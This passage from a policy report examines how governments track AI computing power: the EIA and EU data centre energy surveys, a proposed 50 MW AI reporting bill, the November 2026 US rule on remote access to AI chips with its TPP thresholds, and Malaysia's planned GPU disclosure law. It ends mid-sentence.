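No general federal rule has replaced the cluster clause, and owners of large clusters in the United States do not have to report their computing power to Commerce. The nearest federal rules concern exports. A November 2026 licence rule counts linked data centres together and requires monthly reports from American-headquartered companies that receive chips in five foreign countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

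Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would direct BIS to require location tracking for exported chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee approved the bill in 2026 and that the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version. The Act would not cover chips that stay in the United States.

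The main state laws on advanced AI apply to models and their developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations to report serious safety incidents, among other duties. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Neither law requires the holder of a computing cluster to report it. A developer that trained a large model in five converted mines could therefore have duties in California, while the company that owned the mines and the chips would have no comparable duty to report them.

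## Electricity surveys of data centres in the United States and the EU

No federal rule requires American companies to declare the computing power of their clusters, but many may soon have to report how much electricity their data centres use. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Department of Energy's statistical agency, proposed a national survey on 27 November 2026. EU countries have collected similar figures since 2024. Both schemes have far lower size thresholds than the 2023 cluster clause, so they could cover mid-sized converted sites that the clause missed. However, they collect energy data, which is an unreliable indicator of the chips a site holds.

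### The miners' lawsuit and the 2026 pilots

EIA's early attempts to survey the industry went badly. In a pilot study it reported in 2021, the agency approached 50 data centres and got nine responses, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). In 2024 it used emergency authority to begin surveying cryptocurrency miners. Two mining companies sued, claiming the survey was rushed and invasive, and their lawsuit halted it, Reuters reported.

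EIA had separately published its own estimate on 1 February 2024, which identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with 10,275 MW among them. Sites used only for mining hold no AI computing power, but their owners could convert them. If they converted all that power at Epoch AI's ratio of 1.4 between total and IT power, and installed GB300s as densely as IREN does, the sites would hold about 8 million H100e. That is roughly a quarter of the world total that Epoch AI's figures implied for September 2026.

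After the lawsuit, EIA moved more slowly. In March 2026, it launched three voluntary pilots, with web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies operating data centres in those areas and planned to ask each about at least one site. A company with an old colocation building and a new AI campus could therefore take part without reporting on the campus.

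In an April letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who had asked for a mandatory survey, EIA (2026) listed the topics, including annual electricity consumption, on-site generation, the type of data centre, its floor area and year of construction, cooling, PUE and "server metrics". To limit the work for companies, EIA asked each site only some of the questions, chosen by location. It planned a second set of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by a mandatory national survey.

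### The survey proposed for 2027

The new survey would use Form EIA-872 and cover every US data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). EIA expects about 1,400 filers, 14 times the number of entries in Epoch AI's worldwide database. At IREN's density, 1 MW of GB300s amounts to about 1,100 H100e, and the threshold in the 2023 order was about 45 times that amount.

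EIA's definition of a data centre covers whole buildings and clearly marked-off areas that house servers, storage and networking equipment, including their backup power and cooling. A campus also counts if its buildings share power and cooling, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese report based on a legal alert. The definition would include an AI hall inside an old factory. At a mixed site such as Childress, the operator's choice of boundary would determine whether the mining and AI loads were combined in one return for the whole campus or reported separately for each hall.

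It is unclear whether a site that only mines cryptocurrency would have to file. Reuters describes mining operations as a type of data centre, and their machines are computers. But the definition centres on servers, storage and networking, and a mine has little storage or networking equipment. EIA also surveyed miners separately in 2024, which suggests that it may see them as a different industry.

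The notice does not list the survey's questions. EIA describes the subject only as energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", so the pilots are the best guide to what it will ask. Their question about on-site generation would be particularly useful if EIA keeps it. The Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* cites a count by the research firm Cleanview of at least 46 data centres, with a combined 56 GW, that rely on their own power plants. Much of that capacity must still be unbuilt, since all 99 sites on Epoch AI's list total only 20.4 GW. A survey that asked only about purchases from a utility would still miss a growing amount of electricity as owners built these plants.

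EIA did not state in the notice whether companies would have to answer. It told Senator Warren in April that it planned a mandatory survey, and a March letter published by Warren's office cites a 1974 law that lets the agency demand data from major energy consumers. If answering were optional, the survey could get few responses, like the earlier pilot, which got nine.

The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form then needs approval from the White House budget office. EIA intends to run the survey in 2027 and collect figures for 2026. It would publish only aggregate statistics, under a 2018 law on the confidentiality of statistical information.

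### What utilities and grid operators will report

Congress has meanwhile given EIA a second source by requiring it to add computing sites to Form 861, an annual return that electricity utilities file. The requirement is in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). Aldern's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* explains that surveys of utilities' sales have generally divided customers into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, which leaves data centres mixed in with offices or factories.

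Cryptocurrency mines count under this Act. In the version that senators released in September, a "data center entity" is a customer, or a group of customers at one location, whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) lists AI, cloud services and cryptocurrency mining among the uses covered. A mine that became an AI data centre would therefore appear in the statistics both before and after the conversion. Unless EIA asks utilities to report the uses separately, the conversion would show up only as a change in electricity consumption.

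The definition excludes computing equipment that is ancillary to a site's main purpose. It would cover a factory that a company empties and fills with GPUs, as xAI did in Memphis, but might exclude a few megawatts of AI chips that a manufacturer installed beside a working assembly line. Utilities also know only how much electricity they sell, so this return, like other utility records, would miss electricity from gas turbines like those that powered Colossus.

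Grid operators are building their own lists. In July 2026 PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, proposed a data centre registry under which large users could lose some of their power during shortages (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has since approved a requirement for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads, according to 商傳媒.

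These lists could be more up to date than an annual survey. *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that the Energy Department, in a filing about PJM, recommended continuously tracking whether each project enters service or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled". The purpose is to make the right customers pay for new power plants. A grid operator has to know when a 50 MW load will connect and whether it can be switched off in an emergency. Whether a site can be switched off may help distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from an AI site, because miners accept interruptions that AI tenants usually refuse, but the lists would still contain no information about the chips.

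### The EU database

The EU has required reporting for longer. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power, half EIA's proposed threshold. Operators first had to file in September 2024, and they now have until 15 May each year to report on the previous calendar year. HIVE's 32 MW building in Boden is more than 40 times the threshold.

Each return identifies the data centre's owner and operator, its municipality and the date it began operating. It gives the floor area, installed power, energy and water consumption, temperature settings, reuse of waste heat and share of renewable energy. Operators must also report how much data enters and leaves the site and how much they store and process there.

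The EU's detailed rules of 2024 added server capacity, but this may not reflect AI computing power because the server benchmark in EU product rules tests ordinary processors, memory and disks. A hall full of GPUs could score modestly on it. An authority that wanted to count AI chips would need to ask about them separately.

The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU as a whole. The authorities hold the individual returns, but only about a third of eligible data centres reported in the first round. An operator that didn't report may not have known it had to, or may have had something to hide, and the published averages give no way to tell which.

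Subodha Kumar of Temple University told TechTarget, for its *Regulation watch*, that the European Commission is preparing an efficiency package with a rating scheme and a minimum standard. Kumar regards a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 as excellent and anything above 1.7 as poor. If PUE weighs heavily in the ratings, some conversions will lower a site's rating. For example, a cryptocurrency mine cooled by fans and outside air might have a PUE of 1.05, while an AI hall in the same building might have 1.3. The site's rating would then fall as its AI compute rose from nothing to tens of thousands of H100e.

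### The 50 MW bill

The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, a US bill from June 2026, would apply specifically to AI sites. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced it in the House, and Senator Ed Markey introduced it in the Senate. It would cover any facility "or connected group" with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW that houses equipment for training, running or deploying AI. Operators would report the "full range of environmental impacts" to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year, and the EPA would publish the reports except for confidential commercial information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

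Counting connected data centres together deals with a problem in the 2023 order, under which the owner of five converted mines could hold twice the threshold and report nothing. Each of those mines, with 18 MW of IT power, would draw about 25 MW in total, so any three would together exceed 50 MW. Which sites are counted together depends on whether "connected" refers to power lines, data networks or common ownership. Legal 500 describes a clearer test in the Jobs Act's rules on electricity costs, which combine sites under common ownership or control and apply from 20 MW.

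Without that clause, the bill would miss many large data centres. A study in *Nature Sustainability* examined 403 American sites belonging to hyperscale operators, the companies with the largest data centres, and found an average size of 40 MW, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study*. An amendment published by the Office of Senator Durbin would set the threshold at 25 MW of peak demand for each data centre. It would require operators to report energy and water use to the state, whatever their computers were used for.

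The bill's penalties are fairly mild. EPA would first ask a late operator to correct the failure. If the report was still missing six months after its due date, the agency could impose a penalty based on the site's size and the length of the delay. The bill sets no penalty amount and gives EPA no extra money for the work.

The bill will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control the House, where Barragán sits on a committee that would consider the bill. Getting it through the Senate would be harder. A bill to make large data centres pay for grid upgrades passed the House by 417 to 3 in September, but it got only 57 votes in the Senate, too few to advance. A reporting bill with only Democratic sponsors would probably need Republican votes in the Senate, as well as President Trump's signature.

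It may have a better chance as part of a larger package. Representative Greg Landsman plans to combine several proposals in one "mega data center bill", including disclosure of water use and a ban on secrecy agreements with public officials (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). None of these proposals would make companies count their chips. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) comes closer. It recommends that Congress make EIA collect separate electricity figures for computers, cooling, AI training and AI inference (running a trained model for users).

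### One 50 MW site, three uses

Suppose a site has a 50 MW grid connection and uses all of it at peak. It could be a bitcoin mine, an ordinary data centre or an AI site. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) puts average load at 50% of capacity for a hyperscale data centre and 80% for one that trains AI. The table uses those figures and Epoch AI's ratio of total to IT power, which is 1.4. The mine's figures, a load of 90% and a ratio of 1.05, are illustrative assumptions.

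| | Mine | Ordinary data centre | AI site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand (MW) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| IT power (MW) | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Electricity per year (GWh) | 394 | 219 | 350 |
| Data stored and sent off site | Very little | A lot | Varies |
| AI compute (H100e) | 0 | Little or none | 7,000 to 40,000 |

The sites have the same peak demand, and IT power doesn't distinguish the ordinary data centre from the AI site. Annual consumption seems more useful but can still fail to tell sites apart. A mine that shut down for a fifth of the year to avoid high prices would use the same amount of electricity as the AI site. An AI site that mainly served customers in one time zone might be less busy at night and look more like an ordinary data centre.

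An authority that knew a site was used for AI would still need to know which chips it held to estimate its computing power from electricity data. A 36 MW site would hold about 40,000 H100 equivalents with GB300s at IREN's density, 24,000 with H100s as at Microsoft's SAT14, and about 7,000 with H20s as at Alibaba's Zhangbei. If the owner later installed hardware like that projected for Google's fifth building in Omaha, the same 36 MW could support 180,000.

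The returns would treat the three sites differently:

| Return | Mine | Ordinary data centre | AI site |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA-872, as proposed | May not have to file | Files | Files, perhaps with a different site type and server metrics |
| Form 861, filed by utilities | In the data centre figures | In the data centre figures | In the data centre figures |
| EU database | Probably files, with almost no stored data | Files | Files, with no count of AI chips |
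| 50 MW bill | No report | No report unless it houses AI equipment | Reports if above 50 MW |
| PJM register | Listed | Listed | Listed |

Under the bill, a site's duty to report would indicate that it is used for AI. A site of exactly 50 MW would be exempt, because the bill covers only sites "in excess of" that size. An ordinary 60 MW data centre with a few racks of GPUs might have to report alongside a site devoted entirely to training, and their electricity figures would not show which was which.

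The pilots' questions about site type and server metrics come closest to identifying an AI site. Asking also for the number and model of AI chips would give an authority more information about compute than all the energy figures together. But the company surveyed may not own the chips. EIA addressed its pilots to companies operating data centres, which at a site like Denton would mean Core Scientific, while the chips belong to its tenant, CoreWeave.

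### A change of use between two returns

Suppose that the 50 MW mine stops mining at the end of March 2027 and starts running AI chips on 1 October. In the 2027 survey, EIA would collect the figures for 2026 and see a mine using 394 GWh, if mines have to file at all. In 2028 it would receive the total for the year of the conversion:

394 ÷ 4 + 350 ÷ 4 = 186 GWh

That is less than an ordinary data centre of the same size would use. A statistician might reasonably conclude that the site was in decline. EIA would not receive the figure for the first full year of AI use, 350 GWh, until 2029.

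A gradual conversion would be even harder to notice. If half the site mined and half ran AI all year, it would use 372 GWh, only 6% less than if the whole site mined all year. High electricity prices could cause the same drop by leading a mining site to shut down more often. In the EU, an operator would not have to report a June 2026 conversion until 15 May 2027. A company that converted a site as fast as xAI did in Memphis could complete a large training run there well before either authority received a figure.

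Some changes, such as Anthropic's takeover of the capacity at Colossus 1 or the replacement of old GPUs with faster ones that draw the same power, would barely show up in any of these returns. Monthly figures would show the gap between mining and AI sooner, but they would not help detect a new user or a new chip.

### Objections from operators

The EIA survey looks like a small burden. The agency estimates that all 1,400 filers together will spend 12,200 hours a year on it, or under nine hours each, at a total cost of about $1.16 million, or $827 each. By comparison, AMD is paying Core Scientific $1.8 million a year for each megawatt. EIA's estimate could be too low for companies that have never metered their halls separately. The agency has responded to complaints about haste by running pilots first, and its head, Tristan Abbey, told Reuters that it was taking a phased approach.

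Companies care more about secrecy. The Institute for Energy Research, citing *Wired*, reports that most details of data centres' energy use count as proprietary business information. According to *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026), contracts with utilities are often confidential, and landowners and officials regularly have to sign non-disclosure agreements. A rival that knew a site's monthly load could guess how quickly its owner was installing chips. Annual state totals would reveal much less, although those for a state with only one or two large sites would need extra care.

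The Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade group, also objects to rules that apply only to data centres. Its president, Josh Levi, objected to the bill on grid costs on these grounds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). The objection is less persuasive against the EIA survey because the agency already surveys energy use in other commercial buildings.

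Texas offers the best evidence of what operators will tell an authority and what they will let it publish. In 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, sent more than 250 questions to the developers of over 400 data centre projects, on the governor's orders. Developers responded for about 95% of the projects. ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential, but then asked for permission to publish energy and water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. By 3 December the developers of only six projects had said they were willing, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

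ERCOT thought developers might worry about revealing exact locations, so it offered to publish only the county. It refused to let each company choose which of its other answers to release. The concern about locations is stronger for a small AI hall inside a former mine than for a site as visible as Colossus 2.

EIA's promise of confidentiality may persuade operators to answer, but the 2018 law restricts information collected under such a promise to statistical purposes. EIA could publish a national total for AI sites if its survey identified them, but it could not give one company's response to the officials who enforce export controls, even if the electricity figures suggested that a supposed cryptocurrency mine was full of GPUs.

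## The US licence rule of November 2026 for remotely used chips

Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required suppliers of advanced AI chips to find out who will remotely use chips installed in data centres outside the United States. This gives US export-control officials their own source of information about who uses AI chips. BIS, which ran the 2024 cluster survey, issued the requirement as an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication, although the public can comment until mid-January 2027. It replaced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced.

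American companies have generally needed a licence to sell advanced chips to China since October 2022 (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026), but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries, where a count of chips inside China would miss them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (cited in Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, 2026).

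### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they are going to a data centre that gives companies from certain countries access to more than 12 million TPP. According to Katten, these are 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran, plus Macau. A company counts as being from one of them if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that the chips or servers are going to such a data centre.

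An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

It takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) uses a total processing performance (TPP) of 54,000 for Nvidia's newer B300, which lowers the threshold to 223 chips, reached in the fourth rack of 72. That TPP evidently reflects the B300's unusually high speed with four-bit numbers. With eight-bit numbers, a B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which would put the threshold at 304 chips.

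At the power densities of Microsoft's SAT14 and IREN's Prince George building, 758 H100s need about 1.1 MW of IT power and 223 B300s need about 0.5 MW. EIA's proposed survey starts at 1 MW. The 2023 cluster threshold was equivalent to about 50,500 H100s, measured by their eight-bit performance, or 67 times the 758 H100s above.

The 2023 order counted a whole cluster, while the new rule counts only the part that companies from the listed countries can use. A foreign site with 100,000 H100s needs no licence under this control if it has no such customers, but it does need one if it rents 1% of its chips to a Chinese company.

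WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold "notably low". At 40% of peak performance, 758 H100s would take more than six months to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU's presumption begins. But BIS adds up capacity by data centre or linked group, not by customer, so a Chinese company could rent 7,000 H100s, 700 from each of ten unconnected providers, without any provider crossing the threshold.

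Whether the computing power of several customers at one site is added together is less clear. Katten advises operators to track computing power for each customer group. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to power provided to "D:5 entities", in the plural, which could mean that all such customers are counted together. In that case, two unrelated Chinese start-ups with 400 H100s each would put their host over the threshold.

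The control applies "worldwide", but National Law Review points out that chips installed in the United States have not been exported, so it does not cover data centres there. It therefore covers IREN's halls at Prince George and HIVE's in Boden, but not Childress, Pecos or Memphis. Renting 38% of HIVE's planned 2,000 GPUs to a Chinese company would be enough to cross the threshold if they were H100s, or 11% if they were B300s.

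### How capacity at linked sites adds up

An operator can't necessarily stay below the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings, because BIS also counts capacity across "linked data centers". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the rule's description of these as sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The link can be digital and doesn't have to be a dedicated cable.

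The quoted definition has no minimum network speed, unlike the definitions in the 2023 order and the 2024 proposal. Sites that train one model over slow links, as in Google's DiLoCo experiments, could therefore count as linked. Common ownership and an ordinary internet connection would presumably not be enough, since they don't on their own make several sites work as a unified whole.

The wording leaves room for dispute. The definition joins its three activities with "and", but Katten's summary joins them with "or". With "and", an operator whose sites shared jobs but kept no separate copies could argue that the sites were not linked. The definition also centres on the data centres' infrastructure, so it is unclear how it applies when a customer uses its own software to split a training run between unrelated providers.

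To apply this definition, an investigator could use fibre contracts and network diagrams to establish that sites are connected. The records of the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, would be more useful because they would show whether one queue feeds several sites and whether a single job has run at two of them. Storage records would show data copied between sites, and a customer's contract might offer a single pool of chips without naming a site. The operator holds nearly all of this evidence, and satellite images and electricity bills would not help.

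Take an operator that has converted three small bitcoin mines outside the United States and rents H100s at each to the same Chinese-owned company:

| Site | H100s installed | H100s rented to the company | TPP rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 300 | 4.75 million |
| B | 1,000 | 300 | 4.75 million |
| C | 350 | 200 | 3.17 million |
| All three | 2,350 | 800 | 12.67 million |

When the sites have separate networks and job queues, each is well below the threshold. Linking A and B brings the total to 9.5 million TPP, still below the threshold. If the operator then adds C, the total passes 12 million and the operator needs a licence, even though no chips have moved and the customer is renting no more than before.

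Pooling also makes it harder to determine how much computing power a customer can use. If the scheduler lets the customer run jobs on any idle chip, the customer might be able to use all 2,350 chips, or 37 million TPP, at quiet times while paying for only 800 chips. The rule counts "access", which suggests counting all 2,350. Katten advises tracking the compute allocated to each customer group, which would count only the 800.

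Site C might need a licence on its own. BIS says an export control from 2023 already applies where a company from a listed country is the main remote user of a data centre, using more than 50% of its computing power. The customer uses 57% of site C. If BIS treated all three sites as one data centre, the customer's share would fall to 34%, and the operator could then fall under the new control instead of the older one.

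### When a customer changes

Export-control law normally applies when goods cross a border or change hands. BIS now also treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs authorisation. Chips that stay in the same rack can therefore need a licence because someone else has started to use them.

The table shows how this applies to a data centre outside the United States whose compute isn't used only for product or content recommendations, a use the rule largely exempts.

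| Change | Do chips move? | Licence under the new control? |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned company rents 800 installed H100s | No | Yes |
| A Chinese group buys a customer that rents 800 H100s | No | Probably, because the customer's ultimate parent changes |
| A Dutch customer with 800 H100s starts training models for a Chinese company | No | Yes |
| The owner replaces the 300 H100s that a Chinese-owned company rents with 300 B300s | New chips arrive | Yes, because 300 B300s have 16.2 million TPP |
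| A miner installs 2,000 H100s for European customers | New chips arrive | No |
| A French company takes over 800 H100s from a Chinese one | No | No |

The rule catches some changes that the energy surveys would miss, such as a new user or a faster chip on the same power supply, but only where a listed country is involved. If a miner installs 2,000 H100s for European customers, the site's AI compute rises from zero to 2,000 H100e, and BIS may receive no notice.

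The exporter must apply for the licence for a new shipment. Once the chips are installed, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must apply, according to National Law Review (2026). WilmerHale adds that this includes a data-centre operator that had no part in importing the chips, and that sites run by American companies are not exempt.

At a colocation site with a separate landlord, chip owner and reseller, it may be hard to tell who should apply for a licence. The chip owner seems most likely, but WilmerHale describes the duty as covering anyone "in possession of, or responsible for, the hardware", which might include the landlord. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must tell the recipient in writing that a later change to a restricted use will need BIS's approval, but the landlord might never see that notice.

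Data centres that were already selling a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from the listed countries have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. BIS reviews applications case by case, so a slow decision could force an operator to stop a service that BIS would later approve. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define "significant volume" but says it is reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12 million TPP.

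The exemption for recommendation systems covers tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. A system that also generates text or images doesn't qualify. To use the exemption, the supplier has to give BIS the customer's name, the TPP provided and details of the checks performed. BIS will therefore learn how much computing power some Chinese retailers rent, but not how much most AI developers rent. Katten also found a contradiction between the rule, which exempts existing services of this kind, and its introductory text, which allows them to continue for only 90 days without a licence.

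### Checks on the customer's customers

Before shipping chips to a data centre, a supplier is now expected to obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone from a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The supplier must keep that information and be able to give it to BIS. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough of it, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

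That presumption gives data centres a strong reason to cooperate, because those that refuse may be unable to buy more chips. BIS had already required chip recipients to screen their customers for unauthorised remote users when it began considering licences for certain sales to China, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). The new rule extends such checks to data centres in any foreign country.

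The checks can involve a long chain of companies. A server maker might sell to a neocloud in Norway, which rents to a reseller in Dubai, which serves a software company that trains models for a client in Shanghai. The rule covers that last client, but the server maker has no contract with anyone beyond the neocloud. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that customers may share the same hardware and that their work can move between connected sites, so a list of customers alone doesn't show who can use how much computing power.

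These checks will produce a large amount of information about who uses AI chips, but it will be scattered across suppliers' files. BIS can ask for a file when it suspects a problem, but it will not automatically receive a list of sites or users that it could use to add up a country's compute stock. A supplier also loses its leverage over a data centre after the last delivery. If the data centre buys no more chips, perhaps nobody will ask about its customers again, and BIS depends on the operator to report itself when those customers change.

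### Monthly reports from five countries

BIS will get more regular information about Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have a high risk of diversion. Shipments of advanced AI chips to or within these countries now need a licence whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient or end user has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, in which case a monthly report is required instead.

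Katten's list of key points puts the reporting duty on the recipients, but the body of the same article puts it on the exporter, as do the other law firms. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the contents:

- each party to the transaction and its role, with the headquarters of parent companies and the ultimate parent of the recipient and end user
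- the ultimate destination, and any end user other than the recipient
- the product's name, stock number and export-control classification
- its TPP and the quantity
- the date of each export, re-export or transfer within the country.

Reports are due on the first business day of the next month, so the first would have been due on 1 December 2026. If an American cloud company received ten GB300 racks in Malaysia on 10 December, BIS would know by 4 January that the company had received 720 chips with a combined TPP of 38.9 million. That is far quicker than any of the energy surveys. Because the report names the product, BIS could also convert the figure into H100e or estimate how much power the chips need.

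By adding up the reports, BIS would get a good record of new deliveries to American companies in the five countries. For other recipients, it could get much of the same information from licence applications before delivery. Officials have lacked such a record until now. In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out chips in Malaysia, but in May 2025 it had to ask Nvidia for its sales records, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Megaspeed, which is now under criminal investigation, says its business is lawful.

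A record of deliveries can't serve as a count of the stock because it omits chips delivered before 19 November 2026, which include nearly everything now running in these countries, and doesn't show which chips have failed or are waiting in a warehouse. The reports identify end users in the transaction, but they don't have to list the cloud customers that later rent time on the chips. It is also unclear whether "ultimate destination" means a street address or only a country. If it means only a country, BIS could not tell a delivery to a converted factory from one to a purpose-built campus.

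The largest gap is in tracking chips that are moved later. A resale within Malaysia is a new transfer and needs its own report or licence. But if the American owner moves its racks from one Malaysian building to another, with the same end user and the same use, there may be no transfer to report. A seller would also be very unlikely to report an illegal resale. Finding the chips again would take an inspection or a location check on the chips themselves. Malaysia's plan would instead require data centres to declare their chips.

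### May BIS regulate a computing service?

The government argues that renting a chip can be as useful as owning it. BIS (2026) wants to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". According to Greenberg Traurig, BIS is concerned about faster development of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and changes in the military balance. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

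BIS may not have the power to treat rented chips like owned ones, though the argument for doing so is persuasive, since a model trained on a rented H100 is no less capable. In 2009 the agency advised that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user, and it repeated this in 2014. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* reports that in October 2023 BIS wrote that it was concerned about China's use of rented computing and was still considering how to respond, which suggests that its rules did not already cover the practice.

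BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. The House has passed the bill but the Senate has not. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without one.

BIS can reply that it is licensing the export or transfer of a physical chip and only considering how the chip will be used. This argument works well for a new sale, but less well when a customer logs in to a chip that stays with the same owner, because BIS then has to call the change of customer a transfer. It is weakest for services that began before the rule, where nothing about the chips or their use changes on the day the licence becomes necessary. As WilmerHale notes, the rule doesn't identify which prohibition those licences would lift.

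BIS now maintains that the 2023 control always covered data centres used mainly by companies from the listed countries, and says that violators should report themselves. National Law Review objects that this makes the ban retroactive. An operator that relied on the 2009 advice and now reports itself could be confessing to an offence it had no reason to think it was committing. Katten recommends taking legal advice before any disclosure.

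Holland & Knight, a law firm that advises the industry, also expects compliance to be a significant new burden for companies throughout the supply chain, from chip designers to cloud providers (*Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The burden is probably heaviest for small operators. A large cloud company already has staff who check customers' ownership, while a former miner with 2,000 GPUs may have to hire them, or may find it simpler to turn away any customer whose ownership it can't trace.

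## Malaysia's plan to make data centres declare their chips

On 12 November 2026, a week before the US licence rule took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a new law would make data centres disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. The government also wants to know where each data centre is, who operates it and which large cloud companies are behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). BIS's monthly reports will cover only new deliveries to companies headquartered in the United States, whereas the Malaysian plan does not distinguish between companies by nationality and could show which building the chips are in.

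Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects by then, and 55 were operating. Once all are complete, their combined maximum demand will be about 23.5 GW, according to The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar*. That is more than the 20.4 GW combined capacity of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's worldwide list, although much of the Malaysian capacity is not yet built and some of it will run ordinary cloud services.

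### What the law would require

The government was still considering the law and would expect the disclosures from companies applying to build data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Johari also wants supervision to continue after a data centre is approved, according to Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026), so the disclosure duty may extend to the 55 sites already running.

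The requirement to declare chips would probably be part of the Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which the Digital Ministry is drafting and expects to reach Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. In October, Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) gave the bill's aims as managing energy and water use and ensuring that the local economy benefits. The Digital Minister, Gobind Singh Deo, is also considering requiring data centres to report incidents. He said that a data centre damaged by a flood currently doesn't have to tell anyone.

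Johari later narrowed the plan, telling a Malaysian newspaper in a written reply that data centres will have to declare only GPUs subject to US export controls. The Straits Times reproduced the reply on 24 November in *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The declarations will therefore not cover Malaysia's whole compute stock. They would leave out weaker GPUs, however many there were, and might leave out some AI chips from designers outside the United States. The declared total could also change without any chips moving, because the US government decides which chips are controlled.

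### A permit to leave but not to enter

Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) to export high-performance AI chips of US origin or move them through the country. MITI's announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), relies on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which requires at least 30 days' notice to the authorities.

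Section 12 is a catch-all power for goods not on Malaysia's list of controlled items. It applies when a company knows, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone will misuse the goods. MITI announced that all exports of these chips needed a permit, but a company that suspected nothing might dispute that. MITI was reviewing whether to add the chips to the list, which would remove the doubt.

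Companies can still bring AI chips into Malaysia without a permit. To know how many should be in the country, an official would need to calculate:

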